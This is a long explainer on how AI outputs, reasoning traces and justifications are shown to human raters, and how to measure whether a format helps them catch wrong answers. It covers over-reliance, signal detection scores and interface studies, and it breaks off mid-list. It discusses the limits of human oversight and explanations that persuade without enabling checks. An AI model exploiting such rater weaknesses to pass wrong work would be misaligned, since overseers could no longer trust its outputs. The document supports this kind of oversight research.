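# Presenting AI reasoning and explanations to human raters

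## What raters are shown and what they are asked to check

A rater is a person who judges an AI system's output so that its developers can train, evaluate or monitor it. Much of this work now involves large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Raters often see other material along with the model's answer, such as its working, a summary, a quotation from a source or a diagram. Researchers can also add a readout of the model's internal activity. Some ways of presenting this material help a rater with little time tell right answers from wrong ones, while others only make answers more convincing, including wrong ones.

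Contracting firms supply many of the raters. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reported from leaked documents that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review. The Nation (2025) published an estimate that Google has as many as 12,000 contract AI workers across seven to ten firms. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* puts pay for the OpenAI work at over $50 an hour, while Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* gives $16 to $21 for raters the contractor GlobalLogic hired to work on Google's AI.

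OpenAI uses the ratings to improve ChatGPT's replies. According to Futurism, Google says its ratings measure how well its systems work and do not directly change the models. Ratings are also used for monitoring, where a person reviews actions that automatic filters have marked as suspicious.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, treats training on human judgements as an open problem. *Cognitive Science*, a page of its research agenda, calls the problem "systematic human error". In the setting it describes, a model produces text, code or actions whose quality someone could establish in principle, though perhaps not at a glance. The model knows more about the task than the people judging it and is stronger than any AI assistants they have. It is then trained on their judgements. Individual raters' scattered mistakes add noise, but a weakness that raters share, such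 as limited attention, pushes the training in the same direction every time. AISI gives the example of a rater who may be unable to tell from reading a program whether it will run.

### One item, from question to verdict

In Project Lily, a contractor picks a task from a dashboard, reads a user's prompt and summarises the user's request in a sentence. According to Punto Informatico's *Le conversazioni con ChatGPT non sono segrete*, the contractor then compares four replies and notes at least three points on which they meet or miss the behaviour OpenAI wants. The contractor also scores each reply from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (hard to improve) and gives written reasons. Much of this work is judging style and usefulness. Tom's Hardware reports that the contractors flag obvious mistakes but do not otherwise grade factual accuracy.

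Other raters do have to check facts, and they work under time limits. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) reproduces a passage in which one of Google's raters told the Guardian that her time for each task had shrunk from 30 minutes to 15. In that time she had to read, fact-check and rate a response of roughly 500 words, sometimes more.

In a laboratory study, *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) gave 50 people problems together with a model's steps and final answer. In one problem from the study's prompts, Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each, and the question is how much she has left. The model first calculates the price of the bagels, 5 × 3 = 15, and then subtracts it, 23 − 15 = 8. If an experimenter changed the 15 to 18, the answer would become $5. Participants chose between "No error",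 a particular step, and "I cannot determine". Pointing to the faulty step is called error localisation. Those who picked a step then said what kind of error it contained (a wrong calculation, a false premise, a missing step, irrelevant reasoning or something else) and how it affected the answer. On a separate problem, the same people rated from 1 to 5 how far they would rely on the reasoning, whether they would verify it before using it, and how easy it was to understand.

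The bagel steps are a reasoning trace, the intermediate text that a model produces before its final answer. A trace is one kind of justification, which is anything a model shows to support an answer. Another is an encyclopaedia sentence that names Ulm, shown to support an answer about where Albert Einstein was born. An interpretability output shows what happens inside the model, such as a coloured patch on a CT scan that marks the area the model weighted most in diagnosing lung cancer.

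Lim and colleagues also distinguish a trace from its presentation format, the form in which a person sees it. A designer can change the format without changing the answer. For example, the bagel sum could appear as a plain list of steps, a plan followed by its execution, or a series of smaller questions, each with an answer.

### Understanding, persuasion and verification

A format may help a rater understand how each step of the reasoning leads to the next, but the rater can still miss the error. For example, a reader of the altered bagel sum can see how the model got from 18 to 5 and still not notice that five times three is 15.

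A format may also persuade raters, making them readier to accept an answer whether or not it is right. Persuasion is easy to mistake for help because it raises people's accuracy when the model is usually right. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) finds this ambiguity in a group of earlier studies. In those studies, explanations made people more accurate, but never more accurate than the AI alone, which was much better at the task than they were. The participants may simply have accepted the AI's answers more often.

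Verification means deciding whether the output is correct. A format helps raters do this only if they accept right answers and reject wrong ones more reliably than before. Measuring that improvement takes some care.

A rater's report that a format was helpful is weak evidence that it helped with checking. In the study by Lim and colleagues, people tended to prefer formats built on plans or subproblems, but they were better at finding errors in a plain step-by-step trace. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) describes a test in which people checked AI-generated answers against a source document. Retrieved passages and AI-written explanations both saved time compared with the full document alone, and confidence stayed high, but the explanations led people to rely more on the answers and catch fewer of the wrong ones.

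### When checking is worth the effort

Over-reliance means following an AI when it is wrong more often than one would have erred unaided. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) treats it as a choice, whereas researchers often attribute it to bias or misplaced trust. A person given an AI's answer can accept it, ignore it and do the task alone, or check it. Accepting takes almost no effort. Checking makes sense only when it takes less effort than redoing the task and is worth more than accepting the answer unchecked.

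Suppose the AI is wrong one time in five, a correct verdict earns the rater 50 cents, and a check always finds the error. A rater who accepts everything then loses an average of ten cents per item, so checking is worthwhile if the rater values the effort at less than ten cents. If a correct verdict earns only one cent, the average loss is a fifth of a cent, and hardly any check is worth the effort. The claim is that raters behave roughly as if they did this calculation, not that they actually do it.

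Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies of over-reliance on AI with 731 online workers. Each participant saw a maze with four possible exits and a suggestion from a simulated AI, which was normally right 80 per cent of the time. The explanation was a coloured line from the start to the suggested exit. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the line went through a wall, so anyone who traced it would find the mistake. The researchers measured over-reliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

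An experiment with 340 participants compared mazes of different sizes. On grids of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25, the line made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong suggestion. On grids of 50 by 50, people accepted wrong suggestions less often when they saw the line. A small maze takes so little effort to solve that the line saves almost none. The same is true of the bagel sum, because a rater can multiply five by three as quickly as they can read the model's attempt.

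In the next study, people saw the same path as a list of moves beside the maze ("left, up, right" and so on) instead of a line drawn on it. They accepted more wrong suggestions with the list than with the line, in both medium and large mazes. In an exploratory comparison, the list was no better than having no explanation. Of the five studies, this one bears most directly on presentation, because the path was the same and only the work of matching it to the maze had increased.

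A small follow-up on the large mazes made mistakes as obvious as possible by turning the line blue from the point where it crossed a wall. Over-reliance fell to zero, but only 15 people saw that version. Software also has to find a mistake before it can colour it, and it has rarely done so when a rater is called in.

The account's prediction about benefits also held up. In a study with 114 people, a bonus of 50 cents per correct maze produced less over-reliance than a bonus of one cent. The last study measured how much people valued the explanations. Its 76 participants repeatedly chose between working with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and working with an explanation for less, and the lower payment rose or fell according to their choices. People gave up about 17 more credits for the line in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for the line than for the written moves.

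It is uncertain how far this carries over to rating. The mazes were low-stakes, and some participants enjoyed them. More seriously, every wrong answer came with a visible break in its explanation, but a language model can also reach a wrong answer through steps that all look plausible. Rating is easier in one respect, because a rater who finds a fatal error can often stop there, whereas a maze participant who rejected a suggestion still had to find the right exit.

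Monitoring an AI's work looks harder. AISI points out that nearly all the output an auditor sees may be fine, which makes it difficult to stay attentive. Raters also have little financial incentive to look for errors. If one output in a thousand is bad and each correct verdict earns 50 cents, a rater who accepts everything loses an average of a twentieth of a cent per item, however much harm a missed error might do to others.

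### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a person's decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. Their standard of success is complementary performance, meaning that the person and the AI together do better than either does alone.

One comparison comes from computer science, where some problems are slow to solve but quick to check. An example is colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. The search can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network, but anyone can check a finished colouring by looking at each link once. Similarly, finding a path through a maze may mean exploring the whole maze, but following a given path takes time in proportion to its length. The check is one-sided, however, because a path that crosses a wall does not prove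 that the maze has no way out.

Even a poor AI is of some use if a person can check its answers well enough. Fok and Weld imagine a person who labels images correctly 80 per cent of the time and an AI that is right only 10 per cent of the time, but whose explanations always let the person tell whether it is right. Without needing to trust the AI, the person can accept its correct labels and do the remaining images alone, for an expected accuracy of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82.

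In a variant of the maze question, there are three exits, and the AI has to say which one is nearest. It picks an exit and draws a path to it. A rater can confirm that the path is legal, but to check that the exit is the nearest, they have to search for routes to the other two, which is most of the original task. Fok and Weld conjecture, but have not tested, that this explanation would not produce complementary performance and that showing the shortest path to each of the three exits would. Even then, the rater would have to trust or verify that each path was the shortest.

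Highlighted text, too, is enough to check some answers but not others. If an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia that gives his birthplace, the rater can check the answer from that sentence alone. But suppose an AI calls a film review positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. The highlighted words are in the review and are positive, but the review ends in disappointment, so the AI is wrong. The rater has to read the whole review to find this out, just as they would have without the highlight.

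An explanation can sometimes reveal a bad answer even when it cannot confirm a good one. If the coloured patch on the CT scan lies outside the lung, something is wrong. Fok and Weld give two reasons why such warnings seldom help much. First, models often go wrong for plausible reasons, as with the film review, so the rater gets no warning. Second, a model may be right despite a bad reason. A rater who then rejects the answer makes a mistake, while a more careful rater has to start from scratch and saves no time.

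Earlier experiments fit their argument. Fok and Weld list 29 combinations of study and task, and judge that the explanations did not enable verification in 24 of them. Three teams in those 24 achieved complementary performance, but so did people who saw only the AI's answers and confidence scores, so this can't be attributed to the explanations. In the other five, the explanations did enable verification, and all five showed complementary performance. This clean split is weaker evidence than it looks, because Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations counted as checkable, and did so after the results were published.

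Checking also requires knowledge. A person who does not know that walls are impassable cannot use the line through the maze to check the solution, and a rater who cannot program may get little from a correct explanation of each line of code. AISI's problem starts from this lack of knowledge, because the model is more expert than its judges.

A justification can be checkable even if it is not faithful, meaning that it does not reflect what caused the output. If a model got to $8 by a shortcut and wrote out the bagel steps afterwards, a rater could still use them to confirm the answer. Fok and Weld observe that the complete list of weights in a large linear model accurately represents how the model reached its decision, but nobody could use it to check whether the decision was right.

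## How to measure whether a format helps

Accuracy, the obvious measure of whether a format helps with verification, can hide important differences between formats. It is the share of all verdicts that are correct, so it combines right answers accepted with wrong answers rejected.

Two raters can be equally accurate but accept very different shares of the wrong answers. Suppose they judge the same 100 answers, 80 of them right and 20 wrong. Rater A accepts 76 of the right answers and 16 of the wrong ones, while Rater B accepts 64 of the right answers and 4 of the wrong ones. Counting right answers accepted and wrong answers rejected, A makes 76 + 4 = 80 correct verdicts and B makes 64 + 16 = 80, so both are 80 per cent accurate. A rater who accepted all 100 answers without reading them would also be 80 per cent accurate. But training a model on A's verdicts would reward 80 per cent of its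 wrong answers, compared with 20 per cent for B's.

### Discriminability and the tendency to accept

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out signals from noise, gives a way to tell A and B apart. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats the monitoring of AI systems as a task of this kind, in which overseers look for cues of risk or faulty behaviour. The calculation needs two proportions: H, the share of correct outputs that the rater accepts, and F, the share of incorrect outputs that the rater accepts. Discriminability is how well a rater separates correct from incorrect outputs, apart from any general readiness to accept:

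d' = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is about 0.84 and z(0.95) is about 1.64. The formula is based on a model in which each output gives the rater an impression of how correct it is, and the rater accepts the output if that impression passes a threshold. In this model, the impressions from right and wrong outputs form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, and d' is the distance between their peaks. When d' is zero, the rater accepts wrong outputs as often as right ones.

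The position of the threshold gives the tendency to accept:

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A negative c means the rater leans towards accepting, and a positive c means the rater leans towards rejecting. For rater A, H is 0.95 and F is 0.80, so d' is about 0.8 and c is about −1.2. For rater B, H is 0.80 and F is 0.20, so d' is about 1.7 and c is 0. B is about twice as good at telling right answers from wrong ones, but when most answers are right, A gets the same accuracy by accepting nearly everything.

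Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, show that leaning towards acceptance improves accuracy when the AI is more accurate than the person, and can reduce it when the person is more accurate. They calculated d' and c for ten datasets with over 41,000 judgements, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. They looked only at cases where the person's own judgement differed from the AI's. On average, people switched to the AI's answer 34 per cent of the time when it was right and 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong. Those averages give a d' of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6, so people were poor at telling good advice from bad and reluctant to take it. In 16 further conditions where the AI explained itself, neither measure shifted in a consistent direction. Because this d' comes only from disagreements, it can't be compared with those of A and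 B, which come from all items.

If a rater accepts all or none of the items of one kind, z is infinite and d' has no finite value. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses a common correction, which adds 0.5 to the number accepted and 1 to the number of items. This works badly when a study has many more right answers than wrong ones. In the example, someone who accepts all 100 answers gets corrected rates of 80.5/81 and 20.5/21, and a d' of about 0.5. Their d' should be zero, because they didn't separate right answers from wrong ones, and it would be zero with 50 answers of each kind.

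### Locating errors, time and confidence

A rater can reject a wrong answer for a bad reason. Error localisation guards against this by asking the rater to pick out the faulty step. The score is the share of faulty traces in which the rater picks correctly. It should be reported with the rate of false alarms, in which a rater reports an error in reasoning that has none, because a rater who objects to every trace will sometimes pick the right step by luck. (Berger and colleagues use "false alarm" for accepting wrong advice, so their false-alarm rate corresponds to F.) A blind guess finds the error half the time in a two-step trace but a tenth of the time in a ten-step one, so a format that divides the same reasoning into fewer steps will tend to score higher by chance.

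Time matters because the extra hours a slower format takes could instead go to having more raters check each item. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), 475 people checked the facts in sentences from Gemini's responses. Without AI assistance, they completed about 25 ratings an hour. Single ratings were 75.1 per cent accurate, while a majority vote over an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence was 80.6 per cent accurate. If a new format doubles the time per item, its gain should be compared with the gain from adding a second or third rater.

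Calibration is how closely a rater's confidence matches their results. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) measures it by subtracting the number of answers people got right from the number they think they got right. A rater who guesses 90 but got 80 right scores +10, which is overconfidence. A perfect score of zero can still be useless for deciding which verdicts to recheck. A rater who reports being 80 per cent sure of every verdict and gets 80 of 100 right scores zero, but their confidence gives no clue to which 20 are wrong.

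### What counts as over-reliance

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treat over-reliance as a behavior, distinct from trust in a system. But researchers measure it in different ways. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found three definitions in use.

Ten of the studies count every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance and every rejection of right advice as under-reliance. For a rater judging a model's answers, the share of wrong answers accepted is F and the share of right answers rejected is 1 − H. But this method counts people as over-relying even if they would have made the same mistake without the advice.

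Another ten studies ask for the person's decision before showing the AI's advice, then count how often people switch from a wrong first decision to right advice and how often they keep a right first decision despite wrong advice. The remaining two studies classify every combination of first decision, advice and final decision by whether the AI's influence was beneficial or harmful. These measures all require a first decision, and asking for one can change the result. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work in which committing to an answer first reduced over-reliance.

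A separate group working without the AI helps isolate the over-reliance an explanation causes. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), for example, counts the cases in which people with assistance followed a wrong recommendation and people without it got the answer right. Suppose raters working alone accept 6 of 20 wrong answers, and raters who see an explanation accept 9. The over-reliance due to the explanation is then three answers out of 20, although the simplest definition would count all nine. If a second AI advises raters on each answer, over-reliance can also mean following wrong advice to reject a good answer.

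Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that counting accepted mistakes conflates following the AI too often with following it often enough but on the wrong occasions. Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 40 yes-or-no questions. The AI is right on 18 of the 20 that look clear, but on only 8 of the 20 that look murky. The best policy is to follow the AI on the clear questions and oneself on the murky ones, which gives 18 + 12 = 30 correct answers but still accepts two wrong suggestions.

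Someone who follows the AI on a random half of each kind can expect 20 correct answers, with seven wrong suggestions accepted and thirteen right ones rejected. By the simplest definition, this person both over-relies and under-relies on the AI. But they follow it on 20 questions, as often as the best policy does, so Guo and colleagues would attribute the whole loss of ten answers to poor discrimination. Telling people how accurate the AI is may correct how often they follow it, but they may need stronger incentives or a better display of the information to choose the right occasions.

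### The balanced verifiability score

In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) propose a score for justifications called v_bal. It uses two verdicts on each answer, one from a rater who sees only the question and answer, and one from a rater who also sees the justification. The same rater can give both verdicts. Each item falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the answer is right and whether the verdict made without the justification is right.

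| Cell | The answer | Verdict without the justification | Correct verdict with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive (TP) | Right | Accept | Accept |
| False negative (FN) | Right | Reject | Accept |
| True negative (TN) | Wrong | Reject | Reject |
| False positive (FP) | Wrong | Accept | Reject |

The score for a cell is the share of its items on which the verdict with the justification is correct, and v_bal is the plain average:

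v_bal = ¼ (v_TP + v_FN + v_TN + v_FP)

A rater who accepts every answer scores 1 in both cells with right answers and 0 in both cells with wrong answers. The cells are weighted equally so that this rater's v_bal is 0.5 however often the model is right. If the model is right on 90 per cent of questions, the same rater's plain accuracy is 90 per cent.

For example, Zhu and colleagues report scores for Tulu3.1-8B, an open model, on school arithmetic problems. It scored 0.951 for true positives, 0.827 for false negatives, 0.827 for true negatives and 0.424 for false positives, for an average of 0.757. The score was lowest for false positives, where the justification usually failed to reveal that an answer that had looked right on its own was wrong.

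A rater who ignores the justification and repeats the first verdict also gets a score of 0.5, even if nearly all those first verdicts were correct. A high score does not prove that the justification helped, because a rater who skips it, works out every problem afresh and gets 80 per cent right in each cell will score 0.8. The score is therefore most useful for comparing justifications with the same raters. Zhu and colleagues use it mainly to compare models, stages of training and rewritten justifications.

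### Testing the score on people

Language models did most of the rating in that work, so Zhu and colleagues checked them against 19 undergraduates. The students had first passed a screening test in which they judged a model's solutions and identified the step where a wrong solution failed. The main study used 40 competition-style mathematics problems, ten from each cell, so half the answers were wrong. Each student judged eight problems from the answer alone and eight others with the justification, alternating between the two. They had at most four minutes per problem and could not use scratch paper or a calculator.

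The students were right 83.6 per cent of the time without justifications and 80.9 per cent of the time with them. Each figure rests on 152 judgements, so the gap is about four verdicts. If the judgements are treated as independent, the data are compatible with an effect anywhere from a loss of about 11 percentage points to a gain of about 6. This suggests that justifications offered no large benefit to students who could judge most of the answers without them, but it is not good evidence that justifications do harm. The figures are plain accuracy, not a human v_bal, because quick verdicts from language models, not from the students, determined each problem's cell.

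Zhu and colleagues measured agreement between models and students with Cohen's kappa (κ), which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. When three models gave instant verdicts on the answer alone, their average κ with the students was 0.065, partly because the researchers had chosen problems on which such verdicts were wrong about half the time. When the models could reason briefly first, κ rose to 0.481. When they were shown the justification but did no extra reasoning, it was 0.501. The rest of the work uses these last two settings.

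Zhu and colleagues call this agreement high, which seems generous. On a set that is half right and half wrong, a κ of 0.5 means that a model and a student give the same verdict about three times in four. They would often agree anyway because both are usually right. If a student is right on 81 per cent of items and a model on 85 per cent, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will still agree on about 72 per cent, for a κ of about 0.43. So there is little sign that the same justifications mislead both, which they must do if the model is to stand in for human raters. Zhu and colleagues also report no κ between students, which would show how much agreement to expect.

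These figures justify using language models to screen many formats cheaply, at least in mathematics, as long as researchers then test the promising ones on people. Zhu and colleagues also use language-model raters for factual questions, but they do not compare them with human raters there.

### Injected and natural errors

An injected error is a mistake that experimenters place in otherwise correct reasoning, like the 18 in the bagel sum. Because the experimenters know where the mistake is, they can score error localisation, and they can put the same mistake into every format. Natural errors are mistakes that models make themselves. Both Zhu and colleagues and Jain and colleagues used natural errors.

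Injected errors may be too easy to catch, because an AI's own mistakes tend to fall on questions that people also find hard. Berger and colleagues found this pattern when they looked at cases where one person disagreed with the AI and asked how a second person, who had not seen the AI's answer, would have settled the disagreement. The second person sided with the AI 71 per cent of the time when it was right, but rejected its answer only 47 per cent of the time when it was wrong. Errors planted in randomly chosen problems don't follow this pattern. A format could therefore do well in an experiment because it exposes arithmetic slips, yet do little to help raters catch a plausible misreading of the question.

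When a study uses natural errors, someone first has to establish which outputs are wrong. Jain and colleagues relied on labels from high-quality human raters. If a label is wrong, a rater's correct verdict is counted as an error. A model can also reach the right answer despite a faulty step, so researchers have to tell raters whether to judge the answer or the reasoning.

### The share of wrong answers

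Experimenters often include more wrong answers than raters would normally meet, because a study with few mistakes gives little evidence of how well people catch them. Adding wrong answers can reverse a comparison based on accuracy. In the table, raters A and B each keep their earlier H and F, and only the share of wrong answers changes.

| Wrong answers in the set | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B | Wrong among those A accepts | Wrong among those B accepts |
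|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 57.5% | 80% | 46% | 20% |
| 20% | 80% | 80% | 17% | 6% |
| 5% | 91% | 80% | 4% | 1% |

Rater B is much more accurate than rater A in the first row but less accurate in the last. The last two columns show the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) calls false trust. It is easy to confuse with F, the share of wrong answers that a rater accepts, which the paper calls misjudgment. A's F is 80 per cent in every row, but A's false trust falls from 46 to 4 per cent only because mistakes become rarer.

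The arithmetic assumes that raters behave the same way however rare mistakes are, which may not be true on the job. H and F from a study where half the answers are wrong can therefore give a first prediction of job performance, but that prediction still needs testing at a realistic error rate.

### Whether participants can do the task themselves

Palod and colleagues wanted people who could follow an explanation but not solve the problem, since someone who can solve it may never need the explanation. They recruited high-school graduates and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a demanding Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a 25-cent bonus for each one they judged correctly. The study had five conditions with 25 people in each, and the conditions differed in what accompanied the answer.

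Participants also reported how familiar each problem was. When shown only the answer, they were right 80 per cent of the time on problems they said they knew, which left little room for an explanation to help. On problems they said they could not solve, they were right 46.7 per cent of the time, about what guessing would give. These subsets are small and based on self-reports, but they show how the choice of participants could decide whether a format appears to matter.

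The opposite risk is choosing people who cannot follow the explanation, so that every format looks equally useless. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 studies used lay people or crowd workers. In nearly half of the 22, the tasks had nothing to do with the participants' expertise.

### Ratings of usefulness against performance

Asking people which format they find useful is much easier than measuring what they do with it. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether the easier method gives the right answer. Participants saw 24 photographs of meals and decided whether fat made up at least a given percentage of the nutrients on each plate. A simulated AI recommended an answer for each photograph and was wrong on six. It explained half of its recommendations with four pictures of similar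 meals, and the other half with a list of the main ingredients it had recognised.

Of the 102 people in this experiment, 65 saw explanations. Most of them preferred the ingredient lists to the pictures (63 per cent), trusted the lists more (65 per cent) and found them more helpful (68 per cent). When the AI was right, people did about equally well with the lists (81 per cent correct) and the pictures (78 per cent). When the AI was wrong, they were correct 48 per cent of the time with the lists and 63 per cent with the pictures. The resulting d' was about 0.8 for the lists and 1.1 for the pictures. People were worse at catching mistakes with the format they preferred, but overall accuracy did not show this because the AI was usually right.

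Another shortcut is to ask people to predict the AI's decision. In a separate experiment, 183 people predicted equally well with the same two kinds of explanation, and this time 62 per cent preferred the pictures. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that predicting the AI's decision forces people to study the explanation, whereas people making their own decision can skip it. Even asking participants to think aloud may make them study it. When 11 people did the original task while thinking aloud, eight preferred the pictures.

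Palod and colleagues found a similar gap with reasoning traces. When people rated a trace as helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer, they had accepted the answer 86.7 per cent of the time, and 55.8 per cent of their verdicts were correct. When they rated it unhelpful, they had accepted the answer 35.6 per cent of the time, and 66.7 per cent of their verdicts were correct. The ratings came after the verdicts, so people may have called a trace helpful because they had already accepted the answer.

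## Text, code, diagrams and plans compared

Text and a diagram can hold the same information but take different amounts of work to use, as the list of moves and the line did in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues. Larkin and Simon (1987) offer a theory of such differences in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*. They call two representations informationally equivalent if a reader can work out from either one everything that is in the other. The two are also computationally equivalent if whatever is quick and easy to infer from one is quick and easy to infer from the other.

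Their main example is a physics problem in which the solver has to find the ratio of two weights in a system of three pulleys and several ropes. Larkin and Simon wrote the problem out as a list of statements and also as a diagram, in which every item has a location. They traced how a simple program would solve each version. Both solutions need the same seven inferences, one of which is that a rope pulls equally hard on both sides of a pulley. But with the list, the program repeatedly has to search for other statements about the same rope, which adds up to 138 look-ups. The last inference alone takes 31, because the program has to find both ropes holding the second weight and make sure there is no third. The diagram stores everything about a rope where the rope is, and the program never has more than two neighbouring places to look next.

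Diagrams can also show facts that readers of a text have to work out. For example, a geometry problem might describe a line crossing two parallel lines without naming the eight angles they form, which are visible once the lines are drawn.

These results come from a program with a fixed way of searching, not from an experiment on people. Larkin and Simon also warn that a diagram saves effort only if it groups the information a reader needs at the same time and the reader knows how to use it. For example, a chess expert sees an open file, a clear column running towards the opponent, where a beginner sees some empty squares.

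A rater checking a model's reasoning has to find what each step depends on and then decide whether the step follows. Layout can make the dependencies faster to find, but deciding whether the step follows still takes about as long. If the theory carries over to rating, a better layout should help most with mistakes in how steps connect and least with mistakes inside a step, such as a wrong multiplication.

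### One problem in four layouts

A bathroom has 10 six-inch tiles along its width and 20 along its length, and the question is its area in square feet. The width is 60 inches, or 5 feet, and the length is 120 inches, or 10 feet, so the area is 50 square feet. Suppose a model uses the width's tile count for both sides and answers 25. In prose, its reasoning might read:

> The width has 10 tiles of 6 inches each, which makes 60 inches, or 5 feet. The length has 10 tiles of 6 inches each, which also makes 60 inches, or 5 feet. The area is therefore 5 × 5 = 25 square feet.

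All the arithmetic is right. To find the mistake, the reader has to pick the second "10" out of the paragraph, note which side it belongs to and compare it with the question.

The same reasoning as separate steps:

1. Width in inches: 10 × 6 = 60
2. Width in feet: 60 ÷ 12 = 5
3. Length in inches: 10 × 6 = 60
4. Length in feet: 60 ÷ 12 = 5
5. Area in square feet: 5 × 5 = 25

The reader still has to go back to the question, but can now check one line at a time and say which line is wrong.

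As pseudo-code, which looks like a program but is meant for people to read:

```
width_tiles  = 10
length_tiles = 20
tile_inches  = 6
width_feet   = width_tiles * tile_inches / 12     (5)
length_feet  = width_tiles * tile_inches / 12     (5)
area         = width_feet * length_feet           (25)
```

The mistake is now a wrong variable name. The fifth line calculates a length from `width_tiles`, which a reader used to code can notice without rereading the question.

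As a node-link graph, with the tile size left out to save space:

```
10 tiles wide ---+---> width: 5 feet ----+
                 |                       +---> area: 25 square feet
                 +---> length: 5 feet ---+

20 tiles long
```

Two arrows leave the first number and none leaves the second, so a reader can see that something is wrong before doing any arithmetic. This only works if the diagram shows every number in the question. Software that draws only the numbers the model used would leave out "20 tiles long" and remove the clearest clue.

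If the model had instead written 60 ÷ 12 = 6, the graph would have the correct shape, and the reader would have to do the division to find the error in any of the four layouts.

### The same steps in four formats

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, tested layouts like these on 125 undergraduates. They used 500 worked solutions to grade-school word problems, each with four to seven steps. Fifty were correct. The other 450 contained an injected error, with 50 for each of nine types:

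- a wrong calculation
- a wrong count
- a wrong value taken from the question
- a step that contradicts another
- a missing step
- an invented fact
- a wrong unit conversion
- a wrong operator, such as adding instead of multiplying
- a wrong formula

A language model first labelled the facts, steps, formulas and variables in each solution. Software then turned the same labelled content into four web pages, one for each format.

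The plain version gave the question, the reasoning as a series of paragraphs, and the answer. The three interactive versions showed the reasoning as text, pseudo-code or a graph. All three put the question and a short summary of its quantities in a panel on the left, gave each variable its own colour, and had buttons for moving through the steps. The text and graph versions revealed one step at a time.

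Each student used one format and judged ten solutions, with no time limit. Those who called a solution incorrect had to name the faulty step. Zhou and colleagues began with 129 students and dropped four who averaged under 20 or over 400 seconds per solution.

| Format | Correct verdicts | Faulty step identified | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
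| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

All three interactive formats beat plain text on both measures of accuracy after correction for multiple comparisons. The graph's advantage was the clearest (p = 0.003 for verdicts), while interactive text's was only just significant (p = 0.047). The interactive formats did not differ significantly in verdict accuracy, so the study does not show that graphs are better than code or well-organised text. No two formats differed significantly in time.

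The study also does not show which feature helped. Plain text lacked the summary panel, the colours and the step controls, and any of these could have produced the gain. Interactive text had all three and was seven points ahead of plain text. The graph added another five points, which could be due to chance.

The summary panel might also help less on real work. In the experiment, the errors were in the steps, so students could check the numbers there against the summary. A model that has misread a question may repeat the mistake in its summary, and comparing the summary with the steps would then not reveal the error.

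A more basic problem is that nine of each student's ten solutions were wrong. A student who rejected all ten without reading them would have scored 90 per cent, which is better than the average for any format. The single correct solution can move a student's score by at most ten points, so graph users must have accepted no more than 16 per cent of the wrong solutions, and plain-text users at least 18 per cent. Graph users therefore rejected more of the wrong solutions, but they may just have been readier to reject any solution. If plain-text users accepted 90 per cent of the correct solutions and graph users 77 per cent, the two groups would have been equally good at telling correct solutions from wrong ones (a d' of about 1.9). With roughly 31 students per format and one correct solution each, the gap between 90 and 77 per cent is four students.

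In error localisation, however, extra suspicion followed by guessing could account for only a few points of the 19-point difference between plain text and the graph. A student who rejects everything still has to name a step, and a guess among four to seven steps is right 14 to 25 per cent of the time.

Zhou and colleagues also report the same result (a test statistic of 13.12, with p = 0.004) for overall differences between the four formats in verdicts, in localisation and in time. Three such different measures would hardly ever agree to two decimal places, so at least two of the figures are probably copying errors. The case for the interactive formats depends on the comparisons between pairs of formats, which have separate statistics.

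Zhou and colleagues found no significant difference between formats for any of the nine error types taken alone. But each student saw one example of each type, so each comparison rests on about 31 verdicts per format, too few to settle whether layout helps more with some errors than with others.

### Plans, subproblems and templates

Lim and colleagues compared forms of reasoning that differ in content as well as layout. They prompted one model, GPT-5, in six ways:

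- **Direct answer:** the model answers without a request to reason.
- **Step-by-step text:** the prompt adds "let's think step by step".
- **Majority vote:** the model writes several chains of reasoning, and the most common answer wins.
- **Plan first:** the model writes a plan and then carries it out.
- **Subproblems:** the model splits the problem into smaller questions and answers them in order.
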